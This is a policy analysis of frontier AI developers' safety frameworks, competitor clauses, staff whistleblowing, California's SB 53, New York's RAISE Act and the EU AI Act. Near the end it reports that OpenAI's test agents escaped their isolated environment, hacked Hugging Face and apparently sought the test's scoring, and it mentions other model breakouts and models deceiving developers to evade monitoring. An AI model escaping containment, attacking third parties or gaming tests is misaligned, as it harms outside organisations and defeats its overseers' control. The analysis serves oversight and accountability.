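The clause is narrower than the summary. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It may then lower its safeguards in that capability area only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

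Under a less conspicuous passage in the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This passage does not require a public announcement. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because the world is already more dangerous, without formally using the clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI might answer that those conditions govern any such decision, but the framework does not make this explicit.

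Anthropic's own policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with an appendix on competitors, whose three commitments were unchanged in July.

| Clause | When it applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | A rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, under the conditions above |
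| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, careful competitors | Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Must delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
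| Anthropic, "general upleveling" | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and will have to use its judgement.

A simplified example shows how such clauses can lower standards. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally dangerous models, and each has promised safeguards that stop 90 of every 100 misuse attempts. Birch releases its model with safeguards that stop only 60. If Alder has a clause like OpenAI's, it may weaken its own safeguards, but they must still stop at least 61. Birch cannot use the same clause to go lower, because Alder's safeguards are better than its own. The decline ends there, at a limit set by the less careful company.

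The condition about overall risk may stop Alder sooner. Weakening Alder's safeguards could add significant danger if Birch's safeguards stop attacks that Alder's reduced ones would let through, or if Alder has many more users. Otherwise, Alder might argue that the change adds little danger, since an attacker it turns away can go to Birch.

Poor information can prolong the decline. Suppose each company underestimates by 10 the number of attempts the other's safeguards stop, then sets its own safeguards to stop one more than that estimate. Birch really stops 60 attempts, but Alder believes it stops 50 and moves to 51. Birch then believes that Alder stops 41 and moves to 42, so Alder moves to 33. At every step, each company thinks it is the more careful one. This is why OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation matters.

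A clause like Anthropic's can raise standards instead. Suppose Alder stops 80 attempts, while Birch stops 90 and can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Alder must delay its model until it also reaches 90. If Alder reaches 93 and Birch has the same clause, Birch must improve too. But if Birch stops only 60 and cannot make a convincing argument, this clause no longer prevents Alder from releasing its model at 80.

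OpenAI's clause permits a reduction if even one rival lacks strong safeguards, whereas Anthropic must match its competitors only if all the relevant ones have them. Suppose there are five such rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one does not is about 67%. These figures only illustrate the imbalance, because real companies influence one another and fewer than five may have a highly capable model.

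Developers may know too little to use either kind of clause. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Such a company cannot rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker. It also cannot easily show that they are stronger, which limits the pressure to improve its own.

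### Changes to frameworks after February 2026

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Several developers changed their documents in the following months, but not all in the same direction.

Google DeepMind added capability levels in April 2026. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California and European Union requirements. It wrote that its existing Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in June.

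OpenAI then announced a larger revision of the framework for a different reason. Besides the Hugging Face incident, it had early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August. The measures OpenAI described that day mostly added safeguards.

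xAI's change resembles what Williams and Freund feared, since a firm rule gave way to judgement. There is no evidence that xAI was following Anthropic, though, and it had its own reason to abandon a limit that two of its models had exceeded. In OpenAI's case, the clause that lets it lower its safeguards came ten months before Anthropic's revision. The Future of Life Institute's finding that four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause does not establish who copied whom either.

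Developers borrow from one another and sometimes acknowledge it. In the footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped it decide which dangers to track. Amodei had hoped for this kind of copying when he spoke of a race to the top. Both examples concern procedures, which cost a company much less than delaying a model.

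### Holding to a standard at a cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller experiments. It also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

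This slowdown relates to OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level. By 18 August it had defined stricter security requirements and was running some of Astra's training under them, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

Whether this fulfilled the commitment depends on the dates. If OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards before training continued, the framework allowed it to proceed. But the August post did not state whether all development of Astra had stopped until those safeguards were specified. OpenAI could also argue that the duty did not yet apply, because the company had found only that the model might be Critical. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

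OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It was still applying the 2025 version in September, when it designated its first Critical model. OpenAI had not promised the update, so missing it was not a breach, but the company had to handle the model under a document it already considered inadequate.

OpenAI wrote in its November essay that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, describes holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay the day OpenAI published its essay. Both companies therefore accepted delays without assurance that every rival would do the same, which counts against the view that competition always prevents restraint.

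The delays were short, however, and both companies were among the leading developers. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* thought only the leaders were in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily. The same article reports a more cynical reading from Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, that by announcing a pause, OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and also take credit for restraint.

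A company that refuses to relax its rules can also lose business to a competitor. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military use. Anthropic also benefited from its refusal, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

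### Why rivals might punish or excuse a departure

Developers share a reputation to some extent. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, people called for curbs on AI in general, not only on OpenAI. A careful company therefore has reason to want careless ones to improve, or at least to show that it is different from them. Criticizing them can also win it customers and recruits, so Barak's assurance that he was not thinking about competition does not rule out a competitive motive. But his complaint that xAI had not published a system card was easy to check.

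A company that pays for safeguards benefits if the law makes its rivals pay for them too. In its November essay, OpenAI argued for shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an international standards body, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea.

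Some critics have contrasted developers' support for regulation with their record of opposing it. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that, less than a year earlier, some of the companies now requesting regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws. Max Tegmark told Axios that developers had created the race themselves by resisting attempts to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

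Rivals also have strong reasons to keep quiet. They face the same commercial pressure and often have the same weaknesses. For example, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts by their own models within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A company that criticizes a rival over such an incident invites journalists to examine its own record. A developer that expects to loosen its own framework one day may also prefer that nobody treats loosening as a scandal.

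Rival developers may enforce the practices that most of them already follow but do little about departures that could suit them all. The two best-documented cases fit this account, though they cannot establish it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for omitting a document that their own companies normally published. The known critics of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex were advocacy groups and independent commentators, none of whom worked for a rival. Any developer could face a dispute about an ambiguous safeguard, which may have made rivals reluctant to comment. The Codex dispute was also much harder to explain in a short post, which could be another reason for the lack of known criticism from rivals.

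### What employees have done together

Employees do not always share their company's interest in staying silent, though they risk more as individuals by speaking out. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he gave outsiders rare inside evidence about the company's pledge of computing power. The company also lost a senior critic, the usual drawback of resigning in protest.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, six of them anonymously. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold these companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. The Hill reported that they asked the companies not to silence people with "non-disparagement" agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise the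 company. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* linked the letter to the controversy over OpenAI's decision to dissolve one of its safety teams.

A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from staff at nearly a dozen companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow down alone.

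Some coverage overstated the request. CNN reported in its headline that employees were calling for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explains that the signatories wanted a pause or slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone for one immediately.

The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Dario Amodei, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary also report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had proposed in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work. In response to the letter, Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

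The endorsements gave the letter political weight but made it a weak sanction against the companies. Employees who sign a statement alongside their chief executive are not accusing their company, and the letter concerned government policy rather than a broken promise. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, asked for something closer to a commitment. He wrote in a comment on his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government became involved.

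A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The letter was much safer to sign than the 2024 one because executives supported it, but about 24% of signatories still withheld their names, compared with 46% of the thirteen people who signed in 2024.

The total had reached 1,224 a day later, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put it at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading developers. If that guess is right, a substantial minority shared the concern, but the total does not measure how many would object if their own company departed from its framework.

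### Protection for people who object

The companies have since added some protections for staff to their policies. Anthropic's current policy lets employees report possible non-compliance anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. A complaint about that officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, protect whistleblowers from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

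Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations through a separate company policy, and OpenAI commits to investigating them. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Staff would find it hard to report a departure without seeing the results that reveal it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only assessed company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after the press revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

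A company's internal reporting channel works only as well as the people who run it. A California law, SB 53, also protects whistleblowers. But a safety researcher may spend much of the day talking to outside evaluators, and a policy on formal complaints does not specify which technical details the researcher may share.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, a public dispute arose over where cooperating with evaluators ends and disclosing secrets begins, after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident and published a detailed report in late August. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve "monitorability", the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

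OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it did not publish details.

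The researchers described events differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied doing so. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang, who warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

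On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it strongly supported the actions they requested.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the researchers and that it gave their contact with outside organisations as at least part of the reason. They disagree about whether that contact broke the rules and whether rule-breaking was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published evidence of the alleged violations, and the researchers cannot prove what someone told them in a meeting.

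All three had recently voiced alarm about AI in public, and Korbak had been especially outspoken about the difficulty of monitoring Astra, so their suspicion is reasonable. But Korbak had also written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company had tolerated open criticism until then. OpenAI is also unlikely to have dismissed Wang for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, since it had endorsed the letter.

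Mowshowitz observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, and that current employees had not commented. The employees may have stayed silent out of fear, loyalty or a lack of information.

The dismissals may make future departures from published safety commitments harder to detect, although they were not themselves a proven departure. OpenAI had recently said it would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and evaluators depend on staff who are willing to explain what they find. If those staff do not know exactly what they may share, it is safest for them to say less, whatever OpenAI's motive for the dismissals was.

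## Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The law itself sets very few safety standards, but the state's attorney general can fine a developer that departs from its framework.

### How a framework becomes a legal duty

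The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later training that modifies the model. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with affiliated companies, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish some basic facts about its model but does not need a framework.

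The number of calculations is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law's scope is likely to change over time.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Anthropic's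 2023 policy described catastrophes with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the law covers much smaller disasters than some companies first had in mind.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each. If its framework says that outside experts will test every model above a certain score before release, releasing such a model without that testing breaks the law, even though SB 53 itself doesn't require the testing. If the framework said only that the company "may consider" outside testing, the same release would be legal.

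A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders took part. The report can be a system card that contains this information.

If SB 53 had applied in 2025, xAI could not lawfully have released a frontier model like Grok 4 without any safety report, and Google would have had trouble justifying its 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 exempts a model that a developer shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it, but a free public release hardly fits that description, even if the developer calls it experimental. The dispute over Google's Deep Think update would have been harder to settle, because each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

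Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public records law. Developers may also redact parts of their published documents, for example to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

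SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 has no equivalent defence for a company that departs from its framework because it honestly misread the text, although the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

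SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. It is also unclear which version binds the company between the change and its publication. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it required the company to publish a change before it took effect.

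The whistleblower rules can help the attorney general learn of departures that public documents don't reveal. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

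These protections do not cover conversations with outside evaluators or journalists, so they would be of limited use in a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR.

A large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a prohibited statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- departs from its own framework.

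Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. Four advocacy groups therefore used another statute when they challenged five AI companies in November 2026, as the title of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard, a court might find one violation, or one for each day the model stays available. The penalty section does not give the attorney general power to stop a release.

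### What $1 million means to a large developer

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) was reportedly approaching $20 billion in the spring of 2026, according to Gallagher. At that rate, about $38,000 a minute, the company would need about 26 minutes of revenue to cover the maximum penalty for one violation. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would need about 17 and a half hours.

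Keeping a promise can cost much more than the penalty for breaking it. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion a year needs six weeks to build a missing safeguard, and the delay costs it only 1% of its revenue over that period, or about $23 million. Releasing the model on time and paying the maximum penalty for a single violation would save it about $22 million. The attorney general would have to prove 23 violations to remove that advantage.

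Gallagher concludes that the capped fine does little to deter the largest companies, which is right as far as the money goes. But a lawsuit could also force a developer to hand over internal records that no watchdog can see. A court could find that the company broke its commitments, which is a bigger threat than the fine to a company that cares about its reputation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

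By early December 2026, the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards had led to no public decision, and no attempt to impose a penalty under SB 53 had come to light. An investigation could be under way in secret, but a penalty would be hard to hide because the attorney general can recover one only through a civil action.

The California attorney general's office has been preparing to enforce the state's AI laws. In late 2025 it announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, published at the end of September 2026, mentions continued monitoring of the whole industry's compliance with California laws.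 But when the state sued OpenAI that November, it brought two claims, under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

To win a case over Codex under SB 53, the attorney general would first have to show that the model was large enough to count as a frontier model and that the Preparedness Framework was the document that bound OpenAI. In the reply Nolan quotes, OpenAI said it complied with SB 53. It did not dispute the framework's legal status there.

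A court would then mainly have to decide whether the framework required the missing safeguards even for a model without long-range autonomy, and its answer is hard to predict. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. But a safety framework is not a contract, and a judge may hesitate to penalise a company over wording that reasonable people read differently.

If OpenAI held its interpretation reasonably and in good faith, its public claim to have complied would be lawful even if the interpretation was wrong, but the release itself could still be a violation.

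An attorney general with limited staff may see little reason to start with this case. The text is in dispute, nobody has shown that the missing safeguards led to harm, and the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million. The lack of a known penalty after eleven months is therefore weak evidence that the state tolerates departures from frameworks.

### How a developer can promise less and still comply

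SB 53 gave legal force to xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty, one of the most precise promises any developer had made. From January 2026, xAI could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million for deploying a frontier model that exceeded the limit. xAI dropped the limit at the end of June, so it no longer breaks the law merely by deploying a model that lies more often than the limit allowed.

If the change was material, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days, but xAI did not need anyone's agreement. The law therefore ensures that the public learns of a revision and the developer's stated reason for it, though possibly only after the revision has taken effect. It does not stop a developer from revising a promise just before it becomes difficult to keep, and it does not require a replacement.

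Anthropic kept its most detailed promises out of the document that binds it under SB 53. Gallagher writes that the company endorsed the law but, just before it took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. That framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and the much fuller Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If this account is right, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause did not affect its duties under SB 53, because the promise was never in the binding framework.

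Gallagher thinks Anthropic tried to commit to as little as possible under the law, and that other companies will do the same. A more favourable explanation is that a company that risks a fine for every missed promise has good reason to keep experimental or ambitious ones out of a legal document. The public is better off if the company publishes those promises elsewhere than if it drops them. Either way, SB 53 does not do what its supporters might have expected, because the promises that outsiders most wanted to enforce are the ones Anthropic left voluntary.

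The separate document does not remove all of Anthropic's legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading public statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them. Anthropic could therefore violate the law by claiming to follow its voluntary policy while knowing it was not, even if it obeyed the thinner framework. The attorney general would probably have no case under this law if Anthropic openly admitted the departure, because it would have misled nobody.

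### A break-in that fell outside the reporting rules

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside the existing rules on disclosure and enforcement, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

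The reason lies in the definition. An event counts as a critical safety incident in four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

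An intrusion into another company's computers does not normally injure anyone, and it would count as a catastrophe only if the property damage exceeded $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to covering the Hugging Face case, because the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But the state would have to show that they had deceived the company and had not simply found a technical way out. The rule also excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI could argue that this exception applied.

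On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for possible serious incidents. OpenAI proposed to define such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

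The proposed definition closely matches the attack on Hugging Face but would not cover a model that broke into only its own developer's systems. The proposals, as The Next Web describes them, would also keep the $1 million cap and allow developers to weaken their frameworks. They would still close a real gap, since the dangerous models in July were ones OpenAI was testing internally.

OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode found the company's claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He nonetheless welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks eighteen days before OpenAI did.

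The request came in the final days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the amendments could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed.

### Whether the law should set the standards itself

The AI policy analyst Dean Ball sees an advantage in SB 53's lack of detailed rules. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead.

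Anthropic's experience supports his point about the speed of change. The company employs many of the people who understand automated AI research best, yet it rewrote its threshold for that research twice within five months of adopting it. A legislature that had written the first version into law in February would probably have needed to amend it by April. SB 53 contains one technical number of this kind, the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and the legislature ordered a yearly review because it thought the number might soon be out of date.

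Politics also helped keep the law general. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to test some models before release. According to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*, it would also have let the attorney general sue over any violation of it, while SB 53 limits penalties to certain failures. Groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association strongly opposed even the milder SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

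Gallagher accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards but objects to letting the regulated companies write them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. These bodies, none of which exists for AI yet, would compete under government supervision.

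Ball's argument is a good reason to keep detailed thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let each company judge whether it has met its own thresholds, because an outside auditor can check a clearly written flexible standard as easily as a fixed one. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but does not require an independent check that they have followed their frameworks.

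### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach as SB 53. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) explains that frontier developers must adopt and publish a safety framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. By the time they deploy a model, they must publish a transparency report, which can again be a system card. They also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months.

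New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, which Cooley identifies as the main difference between the two laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 79 minutes. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not yet have penalised anyone under it.

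In the European Union, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Gallagher writes that signatories to the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI take on obligations similar to those in California and New York, including a safety framework that they must follow. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements by other means.

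| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the developer | Its own published framework, plus reporting duties | Its own published framework, plus reporting duties | Duties in the Act, which the code helps it meet |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay" under the Act |
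| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

A European fine could be large enough to influence a decision about a release. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or about eleven days of revenue. A fine under SB 53 would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

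The European rules also make it riskier for a developer to weaken its framework so that it is easier to follow. The Commission can ask whether the remaining safeguards still reduce the risk enough to satisfy the Act, while California's attorney general can generally ask only whether the developer followed the weaker text. The Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026. No fine had become public four months later, but that is a short time for a case of this kind.

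Congress could also override both American laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House's recommendations did not include a federal requirement for developers to have a safety framework.

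## State lawsuits that treat safety promises as deception

Every American state bans deceptive business practices, and these bans apply to AI developers. A developer can therefore break the law if its safety practices do not match what it tells the public, whatever its safety framework requires. In 2026, Florida and California both used such laws against OpenAI.

Suppose a developer writes on its website that engineers watch every test of its most dangerous models, when they only read the logs the next morning. If its framework does not mention supervision, the developer has misled its customers without violating the framework. Another developer, whose framework requires constant supervision, might openly announce that it has stopped supervising. It would be breaking its commitment, but it would not be deceiving anyone about its current practice.

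California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts treat a statement as fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, so the attorney general need not prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by explaining what it had meant by a table in its framework. That defence is weaker in a deception case, which depends on what the public would have understood.

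A prosecutor still needs a statement specific enough to be proved false. "We take safety seriously" is hard to disprove, but a court can check a claim of constant monitoring against company records. xAI's conflicting statements about whether it had instructed Grok 4 Fast not to deceive users can also be checked, and a prosecutor could cite them in court without first showing that the framework was binding.

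### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. OpenAI left out the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California counts about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board and about 700 that then joined the attack. State officials first said the agents aimed to steal an answer key. METR later investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

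Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the company has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

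### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

In the states' first joint response, a letter dated 3 August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Iowa's attorney general led the group, which also included the attorneys general of Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). All fifteen are Republicans, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so OpenAI came under pressure from both parties.

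The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of evidence about this break-in and earlier ones by its models. They warned that courts could penalise the company if it destroyed relevant material. They demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities, and asked it to stop such hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely.

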